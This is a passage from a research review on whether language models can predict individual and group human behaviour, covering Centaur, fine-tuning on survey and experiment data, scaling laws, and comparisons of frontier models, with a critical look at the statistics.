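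Other critics object to treating Centaur as a theory of the mind. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argue that predicting behavior doesn't explain it, and that Centaur behaves implausibly under simple changes to an experiment because it lacks basic human limitations. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, add that no human participants had done the experiments in the text form that Centaur reads. If people responded to pictures or time pressure that the text describes badly, some of Centaur's errors may come from the transcription.

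### What a person's earlier choices reveal

Centaur's prompt contained none of a held-out participant's choices at the start of the session, but by the fiftieth trial it contained 49. The transcripts in the tests on new experiments had the same format, so there too the model could use each person's earlier choices to predict later ones.

Suppose that in an experiment, Dana chooses between $100 in a year and various amounts of money today. She turns down $50 but accepts $70. From these choices, a model can predict with near certainty that she would also accept $80 and turn down $40. The choices show how she trades money against time, but they give the model little basis for predicting whether she would remember a list of words or share money with a stranger.

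An actual experiment of this kind shows how much these earlier choices can help. The specialist model scored 0.66, only slightly better than the 0.69 for blind guessing, while Centaur scored 0.43. But when Binz and colleagues had Centaur predict each choice without access to the person's other choices, it did only about as well as the specialist model. The same happened in a large experiment on choices between gambles. In both experiments, then, Centaur's entire advantage seems to have depended on having the person's other choices.

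With those choices in the prompt, Centaur exceeded the estimated noise ceiling in both experiments. This is possible because the estimate didn't account for how one choice helps predict the next. Dana's impatience, for example, counts as unexplained variation unless the predictor is given earlier choices that show it, such as her rejection of $50.

A person's earlier choices are often the best available evidence about them, so using those choices isn't necessarily a shortcut. But predicting someone's choices from their earlier ones in the same task doesn't mean that a model could predict that person in a new task. The 19 new experiments tested this harder problem with digital twins of the Twin-2K-500 participants, and the twins' predictions were poor at distinguishing one person from another.

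### Does a description of the person help?

Psych-201 made it possible to test on a large scale whether descriptions of people improve models' predictions. The dataset has 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants and, unlike Psych-101, includes information about each participant. Binz and colleagues put this information in a short question-and-answer interview at the start of each transcript. The interview covered age and, where the data allowed, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results. The researchers then compared each model's predictions with and without the interview.

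The effect on individual predictions ranged from *d* = −0.02, a very slight worsening, to *d* = 0.02, a very slight improvement. The largest improvement was about a tenth of that from fine-tuning on Psych-101. The pattern was the same in base and instruction-tuned models, although base models predicted people better overall. It also held when the analysis was limited to experiments on development, where behavior is known to vary with age.

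This agrees with the weak results for demographic details in surveys and reward modeling. But personal information could still be useful. Most of the details in this test were general facts, much less informative than the two-hour interviews that Park and colleagues used. The models may also have been unable to use these details effectively.

The earlier choices in the transcript may also have made the description redundant. Age might help a model predict how cautiously someone will play at first, but after 50 choices the transcript shows how cautiously they play. If so, the description would help most on the first few trials, and the benefit would barely show in an average over the whole session. Comparing the scores trial by trial would test this and show whether descriptions help when a model has no record of the person's behavior.

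Psych-101 and Psych-201 can't show whether someone's choices in one experiment help to predict their choices in another because, as Oh and Gobet note, neither dataset lets researchers follow a participant from one experiment to the next. A model trained on these transcripts can learn how people who play cautiously tend to continue in the same game, but not what those same people do in a different one.

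## Does training on human responses teach a model to tell individuals apart?

Fine-tuning a model, or training it further on new data, can make it better at predicting individuals. The clearest success came from a model that had detailed information about each person and had trained on other people's answers to the same questions. On new questions, fine-tuned models have become little or no better at telling people apart, and some have become worse.

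### What other people's answers can teach

Suppose 800 people say whether shops should close on Sundays, and a model trains on their answers along with a description of each person. It could learn that most people say no, or that 30% say yes, and produce the same mix when it simulates a crowd. It could also learn that people who go to church every week are more likely to say yes, and only this last pattern would help it tell one person from another.

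If a model is trained on answers to a question about whether shops should close on Sundays and then tested on new people answering the same question, its accuracy can rise just because it has learned that most people say no. Comparing the distributions of predicted and real answers shows whether it has learned how often people give each answer. Within-item correlations and de-meaned R² show whether it has learned how people differ, for example that churchgoers tend to answer differently from others. Even then, the model may have learned a rule that works only for Sunday closing. Testing it on held-out questions or whole studies shows whether what it learned applies elsewhere.

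### New people, familiar questions

Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, on the interviews and survey answers they had also given to Claude Opus 5.5. They split the 1,052 participants into five groups and predicted each group with a model trained on the other four. Each prediction therefore came from a model that had seen about 840 other people answer the same question, but had never trained on the person it was predicting. These are the results on the General Social Survey:

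| Predictor | Information about the person | Used others' answers to the same question? | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | None | Yes | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Demographics | No | 60.4% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen | Demographics | Yes | 62.2% |
| Untuned Qwen | Interview and survey answers | No | 69.0% |
| Decision trees | Demographics and survey answers | Yes | 72.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Interview and survey answers | No | 72.8% |
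| Fine-tuned Qwen | Interview and survey answers | Yes | 75.2% |

Given only demographics, the fine-tuned model was barely more accurate than guessing the most common answer. Fine-tuning improved Qwen's accuracy by 6.2 points when the model was given interviews and survey answers. If training had taught the model only which answers are typical, it should have helped at least as much when the model had little information about each person. So the model probably learned which facts about a person matter for which question. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also tested untuned Qwen with demographics alone.

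The decision trees' accuracy depended on how many people's answers they were trained on. With 25 people per question, they scored 57.6%, worse than always predicting the most common answer. With 200, they scored 69.8%, about the same as Claude Opus 5.5 had scored from interviews without any such training. Going from 400 people to 841 still added 1.4 points. A few hundred people are normally enough to show which answer is most common, so the later gains probably came from better rules for telling people apart.

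Fine-tuning also lowered the error on new people in the economic games, where detailed prompts had failed, but it did so by teaching the model a better answer to give for everyone. The average error was 0.24 with interviews and survey answers and 0.25 with demographics, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice. The model given demographics predicted the same answer for every participant in each game, and the model given interviews and survey answers nearly did. A single answer can beat the average because the median minimizes absolute error. In the public goods game, for example, this second model predicted a contribution of 90%, while participants contributed 74% on average.

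### Familiar people, new questions

Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to reproduce Twin-2K-500 participants' answers to the original survey, then tested it on the 19 new experiments. Toubia and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on 500 participants' records and released its predictions of 1,557 people's answers to the survey's withheld questions. Ahn and colleagues compared both models with their untuned versions. The arrows in this table show the change from the untuned to the fine-tuned model, and the last column is in percentage points of the variance in people's deviations.

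| | Spread of predictions, relative to people's answers | Correlation with human item means | Person-by-item signal recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, new experiments | 63% → 93% | 0.77 → 0.59 | 4.3 → 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, withheld questions | 58% → 72% | 0.70 → 0.29 | 5.7 → 0.5 |

Fine-tuning made the predictions vary more, as human answers do, but most of the added variation did not match how individuals actually differed. It also made the models worse at predicting which items get high answers.

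Fine-tuning may have damaged GPT-4.1. Peng and colleagues noticed that the fine-tuned model followed instructions less well, and its average prediction for an item missed the human average by 20 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 9 before fine-tuning. But the bad averages do not fully explain the loss of information about individuals. Two other runs, which allowed some randomness in the answers, missed by only about 10 points, yet their de-meaned R² was 1.6% and 1.9%, compared with 3.1% for the untuned model at its default setting.

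The GPT-4.1-mini result is harder to interpret. Toubia and colleagues don't report which participants' data they trained the model on or exactly what it learned to predict. If it had trained successfully on other people's answers to the withheld questions, its item means should have improved. Its de-meaned R² was only 0.9%, far below that of the ridge regression that Ahn and colleagues fitted to such answers. The result is therefore weak evidence about what better training could achieve.

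### New people and new studies

In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models, which they call Socrates, on a much wider range of questions. Their dataset, SocSci210, contains 2.9 million answers from 400,491 people in 210 experiments, most with about 2,000 participants drawn to represent the US population. The models predict each answer from the participant's demographics, the question and what the participant saw in the experiment.

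The two main training methods compared were supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the answer the person gave. Direct preference optimization trains the model to favor that answer over one that a different participant gave to the same question under the same experimental condition, so it puts more emphasis on what distinguishes people.

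The table shows how supervised fine-tuning changed the predictions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, depending on what data the researchers held out of training. Accuracy is based on distance, so near misses get partial credit. The last column is the average distance, as a fraction of the scale, that predictions would have to move to match the human distribution, so lower is better.

| Held out of training | Accuracy | Distance from human distribution |
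|---|---|---|
| Some experimental conditions | 71.0% → 74.2% | 0.219 → 0.077 |
| Some questions | 71.7% → 71.7% | 0.224 → 0.125 |
| Whole studies | 70.3% → 69.1% | 0.219 → 0.153 |

The benefit shrank as the test had less in common with the training data. When only the condition was new, the model had already seen how other people answered the same question. On entirely new studies, the model produced a more realistic spread of answers but predicted individuals less accurately.

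Making predictions as varied as real answers can increase error. If a third of people answer 1, a third 4 and a third 7, predicting 4 for everyone gives an average error of 2, while drawing each prediction at random from the true distribution gives 2.67. Socrates models based on Qwen2.5-14B show the same conflict between accuracy and realistic spread on new studies. Supervised training improved the distribution more than preference optimization did, but it lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%, while preference optimization raised it to 74.0%.

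Kolluri and colleagues also tested their models on held-out participants from studies used in training. Preference optimization on 10% of the participants raised accuracy from 71% to 75%, and adding more participants barely helped. They suspect their models were too small to benefit. It's also possible that 10% of a typical study, about 200 people, is enough to learn the typical answers, and that little more can be learned from demographics. Park and colleagues' decision trees, which kept improving with more than 200 people, had far more information about each person.

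Ahn and colleagues measured how well the Qwen-based models told people apart:

| De-meaned R² | Training studies | Held-out studies |
|---|---|---|
| Socrates, supervised | 7.57% | 0.73% |
| Socrates, preference optimization | 3.65% | 1.83% |
| GPT-4o-mini, not fine-tuned on these studies | 1.50% | 1.77% |

The figures for the training studies come from answers the models had trained on, so they may partly reflect memorization. On held-out studies, the better Socrates model scored about the same as GPT-4o-mini. Scores for the untuned version of Qwen would show more directly what training changed.

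Part of the supervised model's drop comes from its item means, which correlated 0.91 with the human ones on training studies but only 0.50 on held-out studies. Errors in the item means reduce de-meaned R² by a percentage equal to their share of the variance in the predicted deviations. They could explain the whole drop from 7.57% to 0.73% only if that share were at least 90% on the held-out studies. The model had therefore probably also learned links between demographics and answers that didn't carry over to new studies.

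More training on demographics may never do much to improve predictions of individual judgments. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei et al., 2025) fine-tuned models to predict how individuals rate texts. Including each rater's gender, age, race and education didn't significantly improve the predictions, but training on each rater's earlier ratings improved them by a relatively large margin.

### Linking one person's behavior across tasks

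Data on a person's behavior are most useful if they help predict what that person will do in a different situation. Centaur's training data don't link people across experiments, so Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Centaur*, had 601 people complete several tasks each and released data on 591 of them. The 12 tasks cover learning from rewards, weighing risks and delays, learning patterns, and social decisions such as dividing money. Each person received the tasks from two of these four categories.

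Their model, Cross-Centaur, is given a person's choices in one task and a description of a second task, then predicts the person's choices in the second task one at a time. As in Centaur's tests, it is also given the person's earlier choices in the second task. The researchers first trained Qwen3-8B on Centaur's data to get a smaller version of Centaur, then trained that model on the linked data.

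Cross-Centaur predicted held-out people's responses on one task from their responses on another better than the small Centaur did, with a negative log-likelihood 0.04 to 0.08 lower. But Cross-Centaur, unlike the small Centaur, had trained on these 12 tasks. Its advantage was about as large when it had no record of the person's responses on a different task, so much of the advantage may come from training on the tasks.

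A second experiment isolates the personal part better. The researchers gave Cross-Centaur the right person's record from the first task, someone else's record, or no record at all:

| Task to be predicted | Same person's record | Another person's record | No record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from rewards | 0.774 | 0.798 | 0.810 |
| Risks and delays | 0.790 | 0.858 | 0.889 |
| Learning patterns | 0.780 | 0.786 | 0.804 |
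| Social decisions | 1.065 | 1.119 | 1.125 |

The model predicted best in every category when it had the right person's record, so Asano and colleagues have good evidence that it used information about the individual. The effect was modest. It was largest for risks and delays, where the typical probability the model gave to the person's actual choice rose from about 42% with someone else's record to 45% with the right one. For learning patterns, whose record the model had made almost no difference. Someone else's record was also better than none, so part of the benefit comes from seeing how any person behaves.

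The comparison may slightly overstate the value of personal information, because Cross-Centaur had learned to rely on the record and a wrong one could make its predictions less accurate. A model trained on mismatched records would be a fairer baseline.

The researchers also held out whole tasks. Cross-Centaur beat Centaur on nine of the 12, but its average advantage across all 12 was only about 0.006. Its average advantage on familiar tasks with new people was equally small in the same task-by-task comparison, which is hard to reconcile with the advantage of 0.04 to 0.08 in the main results. So far, there is little evidence that training on linked behavior teaches a model to predict individuals in unfamiliar kinds of tasks.

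### Which ingredient matters?

Detailed information about the person seems to matter most. Models given only demographics learned little about individuals that carried over to new people or new studies, no matter how many answers they were trained on. When a model does have detailed information, other people's answers to the same question help it infer what that information implies about the person's answer.

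How much training on human responses helps depends on what the model has already learned. On the General Social Survey, Claude Opus 5.5 came within 2.4 points of the fine-tuned Qwen without this training. On the Twin-2K-500 questions, a prompted language model trailed the ridge regression by much more. Linked behavioral data has helped a little, but the only test had about 600 people, far fewer than the datasets used to train Socrates and Centaur.

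An AI system with a record of one overseer's decisions could therefore also benefit from other people's judgments of the same cases. Predicting the overseer's decisions on a new kind of case would be much harder, and fine-tuning has not yet helped much with that. Park and colleagues' data would allow a better test of whether it can. Researchers could fine-tune a model on interviews and the answers to half of the survey questions, then have it predict new people's answers to the other half. If it told those people apart better than the untuned model did, it would have learned something general about how people's lives relate to their opinions.

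## Does accuracy rise with model size, and where does it level off?

Larger models usually predict people better, but how much better depends on the task. Size helps a lot when predicting group opinions and choices in unfamiliar experiments. It helps much less when predicting votes between chatbot responses, and hardly at all once a model has been fine-tuned on the experiments being predicted. There is less evidence about individuals, and it is mixed.

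### What a scaling law predicts

As developers spend more computing power on training a language model, its loss (its negative log-likelihood or a similar measure of error) tends to fall in a regular way. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, write this scaling law as

log(loss) = α + β × log(compute)

where β is negative. Every tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the loss by the same fraction, 10^β. If β is −0.05, for example, a loss of 0.80 falls to 0.71 with ten times the compute and to 0.64 with a hundred times. Each step costs ten times as much as the one before and gains slightly less.

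Researchers count compute in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. Training takes roughly six FLOPs per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a model with one billion parameters trained on 17 billion tokens uses about 10^20 FLOPs.

The formula implies that the loss approaches zero with enough compute, which is impossible when predicting people because their answers are partly random. If someone chooses option A 70% of the time, even a model that gives A a probability of exactly 70% has a loss of 0.61. A more realistic formula would add a constant for this unavoidable loss, and the curve would flatten as it approached that constant. Over a short range of model sizes, the two formulas can be hard to tell apart.

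Falling loss also doesn't guarantee rising accuracy. Here are four models' predictions for the same person:

| Probability the model gives A | Average loss | Percent correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.70 | 30% |
| 0.51 | 0.69 | 70% |
| 0.60 | 0.63 | 70% |
| 0.70 | 0.61 | 70% |

Accuracy rises only when the model switches its guess from B to A, and loss changes very little at that point. Most of the improvement in loss comes later and doesn't change any guesses. Loss is therefore good for detecting steady progress, but forecasting accuracy requires separate evidence about how the two are related.

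### Three kinds of prediction

To isolate the effect of compute, Ziems and colleagues tested 85 models with 0.2 to 12 billion parameters that shared an architecture and a source of training text. At each compute budget, from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs, they used the best of several combinations of model size and amount of text. They also tested 35 existing open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters to see how loss relates to accuracy in more capable models. All of these were base models.

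| What the models predicted | Source of the data | Variation in loss explained by compute |
|---|---|---|
| How a demographic group's answers are distributed | World Values Survey | 85% |
| A participant's next choice in an experiment | Psych-101 | 97% |
| A person's survey answer in 2019, from their answers since 1986 | Americans' Changing Lives | 88% |

The percentages measure how closely the results follow a straight line, not how steep the line is. The forecasts of individuals improved very predictably but also very slowly.

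### Can the error on group opinions reach zero?

For the World Values Survey, the researchers defined groups by seven attributes, including country, age, education and religiosity, and required at least 30 respondents per question. They scored predictions by KL divergence, the extra loss that results when a model's predicted distribution differs from the real one. This measure excludes the randomness of individual answers, so a perfect prediction scores zero.

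The lowest average error of any open model was 0.23 for India and 0.48 for Myanmar. If 80% of a group answers yes to a yes-or-no question, an error of 0.23 is like predicting 47%, and 0.48 is like predicting 32%. Both errors are large, but Ziems and colleagues estimate that the error for Myanmar could approach zero with as little as 83 times the compute.

That estimate doesn't follow from their scaling law. They divide the error of 0.48 by the slope of 0.25 to get the number of tenfold increases needed, as if each one subtracted 0.25 from the error. In the formula above, a slope of −0.25 means that each tenfold increase multiplies the error by 0.56. The difference matters a great deal:

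| Compute, relative to now | Error if each tenfold increase subtracts 0.25 | Error under the scaling law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 83 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | −0.27 | 0.09 |

Error can't fall below zero, so the subtraction can't continue for long. Under the scaling law, 83 times the compute would reduce the error by two thirds, but on the same yes-or-no question, the remaining error would still be like predicting 53% instead of 80%.

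The measured error also has a floor, because a group of 30 respondents is a small sample. On a question with four options, a model that perfectly predicted the whole population's opinions would still have an average error of about 0.05 when compared with 30 people's answers. By the scaling law, reducing the error for Myanmar to 0.05 would take about 8,500 times the compute.

The slope for Myanmar also may not hold for real models, because it comes from small models that differed only in size and amount of training. Among the 35 open models, which differ in many other ways, general ability on standard benchmarks explained 60% of the variation in error for Canada but only 8% for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan. Ziems and colleagues suspect that the training text is responsible. In a sample of a billion tokens, they found 27,107 mentions of large Canadian cities and 761 of large cities in Myanmar.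 Across countries, the number of mentions correlated 0.7 with how closely error tracked general ability. Improving a model's general skills may therefore do little to reduce its error for people who rarely appear in its training text.

### Experiments where accuracy may not follow

On the Psych-101 experiments, larger models generally had lower loss, but the effect on accuracy varied. The open models already exceeded 90% accuracy on a few experiments. On one slot-machine task, the best open model was right 72% of the time, and Ziems and colleagues estimate that 40 times the compute would raise this to 90%. The estimate assumes that participants' choices are regular enough to predict that accurately, which can't be established from a scaling law fitted to small models.

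They don't expect scale alone to improve accuracy on at least a third of the experiments. In one of these, where participants had to work out how the rewards of different options were related, more compute didn't reduce the loss at all. In seven others, loss predicted accuracy poorly. In the experiment where people pick the odd one out of three objects, for example, compute explained 82% of the variation in loss among the controlled models, but loss explained only 24% of the variation in accuracy among the open models.

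A weak link between loss and accuracy may mean that the models are missing something about how people think, which is how Ziems and colleagues interpret several of these cases. The link would also be weak if the models already guessed the most likely choice on nearly every trial, because better probabilities could then hardly raise their accuracy. Without a noise ceiling for each experiment, it is hard to know which explanation applies.

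The researchers also fine-tuned seven models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on Psych-101. They then tested whether larger models did better on the five experiments where scaling had been weakest and on two where it had been strong. Larger models did significantly better on both experiments with strong scaling, but on only one of the other five, a task in which people differ in how they value delayed rewards. This suggests that the weak results weren't only due to badly worded prompts or a lack of relevant training. But the test set had only 520 transcripts across all the experiments, so the study could easily have missed small benefits of size.

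### Forecasting one person's later answers

Americans' Changing Lives has surveyed the same people up to six times since 1986. In one example from the study, a person said they talked on the phone with friends, neighbors or relatives two or three times a week in 1989 and 1994, and once a day in 2001 and 2011. The model has to predict that person's answer for 2019.

The best open model, Yi 1.5 34B, was right 65% of the time. It isn't clear how impressive that is, because the prompt usually contains the person's earlier answers to the same question. Always repeating the latest answer might do nearly as well. That would be a better baseline here than random guessing.

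Ziems and colleagues estimate that raising accuracy by five more points would require the loss to fall by 0.36, from about 0.9, and that this would take over 1,000 times the compute. Assuming six operations per parameter per token, Yi 1.5 34B took about 7 × 10^23 FLOPs to train, which is already some 7,000 times the compute of the largest run in the controlled experiment. They cite a scaling law that stayed accurate 300 times beyond its largest run, but their forecast extrapolates much further, so it is better read as a sign that progress will be slow than as an estimate of the compute needed.

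The estimated upper limit on accuracy is 77% if current trends continue. This figure appears to come from extending the straight line between loss and accuracy until the loss reaches zero. If a fall of 0.36 in loss adds five points, eliminating the entire current loss of 0.9 would add 12.5 points to the current 65%. But a model with zero loss would have given every actual answer a probability of 100%, so it would be right every time. The relationship therefore can't stay linear all the way to zero loss, and the 77% figure is weak evidence of how predictable people are. The real ceiling could be higher or lower. Asking the same people the 2019 questions again a few weeks later would give a much better estimate.

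### Larger models and the spread of answers

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, tested a wider range of models, 45 in all, from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, to measure how size affects predictions about groups. The models predicted the distribution of a group's answers to questions from 20 datasets, including moral dilemmas, personality questionnaires and opinion surveys.

A score of 0 on SimBench means that a model does no better than predicting equal shares for all options, and 100 means a perfect match. Suppose 80% of a group chooses A and 20% chooses B. Equal shares would misplace 30% of the answers. A model that predicts 68% for A misplaces 12%, which removes 60% of that error and scores 60. (The benchmark divides by the average error of equal shares across a whole dataset, so that questions with evenly split answers don't distort the result.)

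The best model on SimBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Hu and colleagues found that within model families, each doubling of size added roughly the same number of points. SimBench scores also had a correlation of 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. This suggests that models get better at predicting groups as their general ability improves, at least for the mostly well-documented populations in such datasets.

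Ziems and colleagues see diminishing returns among larger models in the same results, and some of the published scores support this. The assistant versions of Qwen2.5 scored −12.0 with 3 billion parameters, 23.8 with 32 billion and 27.6 with 72 billion. If the gain per doubling had stayed the same after 32 billion, the largest model would have scored about 36. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, scored only 28.4, but it comes from a different family, so the comparison is less direct. Three models from one family are too few to establish where the gains start to slow. The gains among small models may also have been large because the smallest did worse than a uniform guess, and learning to avoid absurd predictions is easier than learning what people think.

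### Why reward models gain less on human preferences

How reward models scale depends strongly on whether the test has a correct answer. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They counted the answer with more net upvotes as the preferred one, and tracked the loss on 12 tests during training.

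On adversarial tests, where the worse response looks good but contains an error or misses the point, loss fell steadily for all model sizes. On objective tests, such as math and programming, the 1.5B model never improved. The 7B model improved on some and got worse on harder ones, and only the 72B model improved on all of them. The subjective tests used votes from Chatbot Arena, judgments by trained annotators and preferences labeled by GPT-4. On these tests, every model's loss leveled off after about 3 million pairs or began to rise, and the 72B model had no clear advantage over the 7B model.

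The researchers' main explanation is style. Early in training, their models relied heavily on length. They were right on 82% of pairs in which people had preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those in which people had preferred the shorter one. With more training and larger models, accuracy on the second group rose and predictions depended less on length and formatting. Arena voters may like long, well-formatted responses more than Stack Exchange voters do. If so, a model that relies less on style would predict Arena votes less accurately even as it got better at judging content.

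To test this, Wang and colleagues combined each model's scores with four measures of style: length and the number of lists, headings and bold passages. They fitted the weights to the human choices, so that every model had the same help in accounting for style. The 72B model then beat the 7B model on the Arena votes, which suggests that style had been hiding a benefit of size.

But correcting for style didn't make loss fall with more training data, and the researchers say this remains unexplained. The trained annotators' judgments are the clearest evidence against the style explanation, because the correction barely changed the results on that test. Style therefore can't be what kept the loss from falling there. The analysis also rescaled each model's scores to fit the test data, which should have removed most of the effect of overconfidence, where a model that becomes surer of its scores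 incurs a larger loss each time raters prefer the response it scored lower. Stack Exchange voters' preferences may differ from other raters' in ways nobody has measured, so that more of their votes stop helping.

Size does help a little once a model has trained on more relevant preferences. The researchers fine-tuned their 7B and 72B models on 800,000 further preference pairs, with these results after the correction for style:

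| Test | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Arena users' votes | 66.8% | 68.9% |
| Correct answers to MMLU-Pro questions | 70.3% | 79.3% |
| Working code | 76.8% | 82.4% |
| Correct answers to graduate-level science questions | 57.6% | 63.8% |

The tenfold increase in size added about two points on people's votes and five to nine points on the other tests. With two other fine-tuning datasets, it added two to three points on the votes.

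The best Skywork model matched about 80% of votes from the same source with only 8 billion parameters. Unless test votes leaked into its training data, 69% is well below the highest accuracy achievable on these votes, and the choice of training data matters more than a tenfold difference in size.

### A narrow band on familiar experiments

Fine-tuning can also make size nearly irrelevant for predicting choices in experiments. Oh and Gobet provide the clearest evidence because they varied model size, the amount of data and the extent of fine-tuning separately when training models on Psych-101. Their main comparison covers eight models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The scores are average negative log-likelihoods in nats (units based on the natural logarithm).

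| Test | Worst of the eight models | Best of the eight models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.537 | 0.509 | 0.028 |
| 18 new experiments | 1.033 | 0.788 | 0.244 |

The typical probability that a model assigned to a person's actual choice ranged only from 58% to 60% on familiar experiments, and from 36% to 45% on new ones. On the new experiments, the largest model in each family did best.

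Fine-tuning lowered the loss on familiar experiments by 0.188 on average, about ten times as much as going from the smallest to the largest model in a family. It also removed most of the advantage of larger models on those experiments, but little of it on new ones. Before fine-tuning, a tenfold increase in the size of a Qwen3 model lowered the loss by 0.062 on familiar experiments and 0.118 on new ones. After fine-tuning, it lowered the loss by 0.014 and 0.104. A small model can learn how people behave in a particular game if it is trained on enough examples of people playing it. In a new game, a model has to rely on what it learned from ordinary text, and larger models have learned more.

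A larger model would have little advantage over a smaller one in predicting an overseer's routine decisions if it had trained on many similar decisions, but it might do much better when the overseer faces an unfamiliar kind of case.

Oh and Gobet also varied how much fine-tuning could change a model. They used adapters, which leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small set of additional ones. A higher-rank adapter has more of these additional parameters. With rank-4 adapters, a model needed 8 billion parameters to match their rerun of Centaur, which has 70 billion. With rank-32 adapters, a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched it. The smallest Qwen3 model with a rank-64 adapter scored 0.513, slightly better than the 14B model with a rank-4 adapter, which scored 0.516 (lower is better).

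### Human noise or a limit of the method?

All of these models may have learned nearly everything predictable about the choices, with human randomness accounting for the remaining error. That would explain why their results fall in a narrow band despite differences in model family, size and adapter. Oh and Gobet therefore suggest using such models to estimate the noise ceiling for experiments like those in the training data, so that psychologists can see how much their theories could improve.

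But the models were all trained on the same transcripts, with the same objective and the same kind of adapter, and their architectures are broadly similar. If this training method misses some pattern in people's behavior, all the models will probably miss it. Oh and Gobet acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

Their results with different amounts of training data suggest that the models haven't quite reached the limit. Each doubling of the data, starting from a sixteenth of the full set, lowered the 14B model's loss by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and then 0.008. The gains shrink by about a fifth each time. If that continued indefinitely, further doublings would lower the loss by another 0.03 in total, from 0.51 to about 0.48. This is a rough extrapolation from four numbers, but the remaining gain would be as large as the entire band. The added data came from more participants in the same 160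 experiments, so the benefit of adding new kinds of experiment is unknown.

Other information about the person might lower the loss further, as people's own records from a different task did for Cross-Centaur. Some of what looks like noise in a single transcript is therefore a stable difference between people that can't be seen in that transcript. The band is best seen as an estimate of the lowest loss current methods can reach from one session, which is higher than the minimum set by human randomness.

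### Do newer frontier models know individuals better?

Companies rarely disclose the size of their leading models, so comparisons between generations can only show whether more capable models do better. For the 19 new experiments with Twin-2K-500 participants, Ahn and colleagues scored five models that had each received the full survey record:

| Model | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 3.44% |
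| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.14% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.05% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.81% |
| GPT-5 | 2.19% |

The newer and generally more capable GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were the worst at telling people apart. GPT-4.1's score here is from its default setting, which allows some randomness. Turning the randomness off raised its score to 4.44%, and the other models might have improved too. If GPT-5 had improved by the same proportion, it would have scored about 3.2%, still below GPT-4.1. Both newer models also reason before they answer, which could have affected their scores.

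More capable models have an advantage over much weaker ones. When the prompt contained a short psychological summary instead of the full record, GPT-4.1 scored 3.69%, while Llama scored 0.18% and Centaur 0.20%. Centaur's ability to predict the next choice in an experiment evidently doesn't help it use a description to tell people apart.

On the original Twin-2K-500 questions, GPT-4.1 scored 6.20% and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini scored 3.87% when both used the same output format. But GPT-4.1 fell to 4.74% with another format, and GPT-4.1-mini rose to 5.28% when it answered in plain text. Changing the format therefore shifted each model's score by about 1.4 to 1.5 percentage points, compared with a gap of 2.3 points between the models when they used the same format.

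The ridge regression did at least twice as well with the same survey records, so noise in people's answers isn't what limits these models' accuracy. The newest models in the released predictions, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from 2025, so progress may have resumed since then.

Park and colleagues found that, with interviews and survey answers in the prompt, the newer Claude Opus 5.5 was 4.5 points more accurate than GPT-4o on the General Social Survey. That closes about 40% of the gap between GPT-4o's accuracy and the rate at which people repeat their own answers when retested, although the two models' prompts weren't identical. When Claude Opus 5.5 had only demographics, its answers varied too little between people, a problem GPT-4o barely had.

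Size alone doesn't explain this progress, because Qwen3.5-27B, which is small by current standards, did slightly better than GPT-4o even without fine-tuning.

The overlap between prompts and questions on the General Social Survey may explain why progress shows up there and not in the 19 experiments. More capable models are better at finding and using clues to a person's answer, but this helps less when the prompt contains few clues. Running Claude Opus 5.5 on the 19 experiments would be a simple test of this.

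### Where the gains level off

The table below compares the trends. The sizes are in billions of parameters.

| What the models predicted | Sizes tested | Trend with size or capability | Where it levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions of demographic groups (Ziems and colleagues) | 0.2–70 | Error falls steadily with compute, but tracks general ability poorly for some countries | No plateau seen; the error can't reach zero |
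| Choices in experiments, without fine-tuning (Ziems and colleagues) | 0.2–70 | Loss usually falls; accuracy may not follow in a third of experiments | Varies by experiment |
| One person's later survey answers (Ziems and colleagues) | 0.2–70 | Very slow: five points for over 1,000 times the compute | Best so far 65%; the estimated limit of 77% is unreliable |
| Distribution of a group's answers (Hu and colleagues) | 0.5–405 | Similar gain from each doubling | Gains seem to shrink above about 32 |
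| Votes between chatbot responses (Wang and colleagues) | 1.5–72 | Two to three points from 7 to 72, after fine-tuning | Loss stops falling after about 3 million forum pairs |
| Choices in familiar experiments, after fine-tuning (Oh and Gobet) | 0.6–14 | Almost flat | Loss of 0.51 to 0.54 |
| Choices in new experiments, after fine-tuning (Oh and Gobet) | 0.6–14 | Clear improvement | No plateau seen |
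| Differences between people in 19 new experiments (Ahn and colleagues) | Mostly undisclosed | No gain from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 | De-meaned R² of 2% to 4%, against 9% for a regression |
| Individuals' General Social Survey answers (Park and colleagues) | Mostly undisclosed | Up 4.5 points from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5 | No plateau seen; retest agreement is 79.5% |

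## Does training a model to be an assistant make it worse at predicting people?

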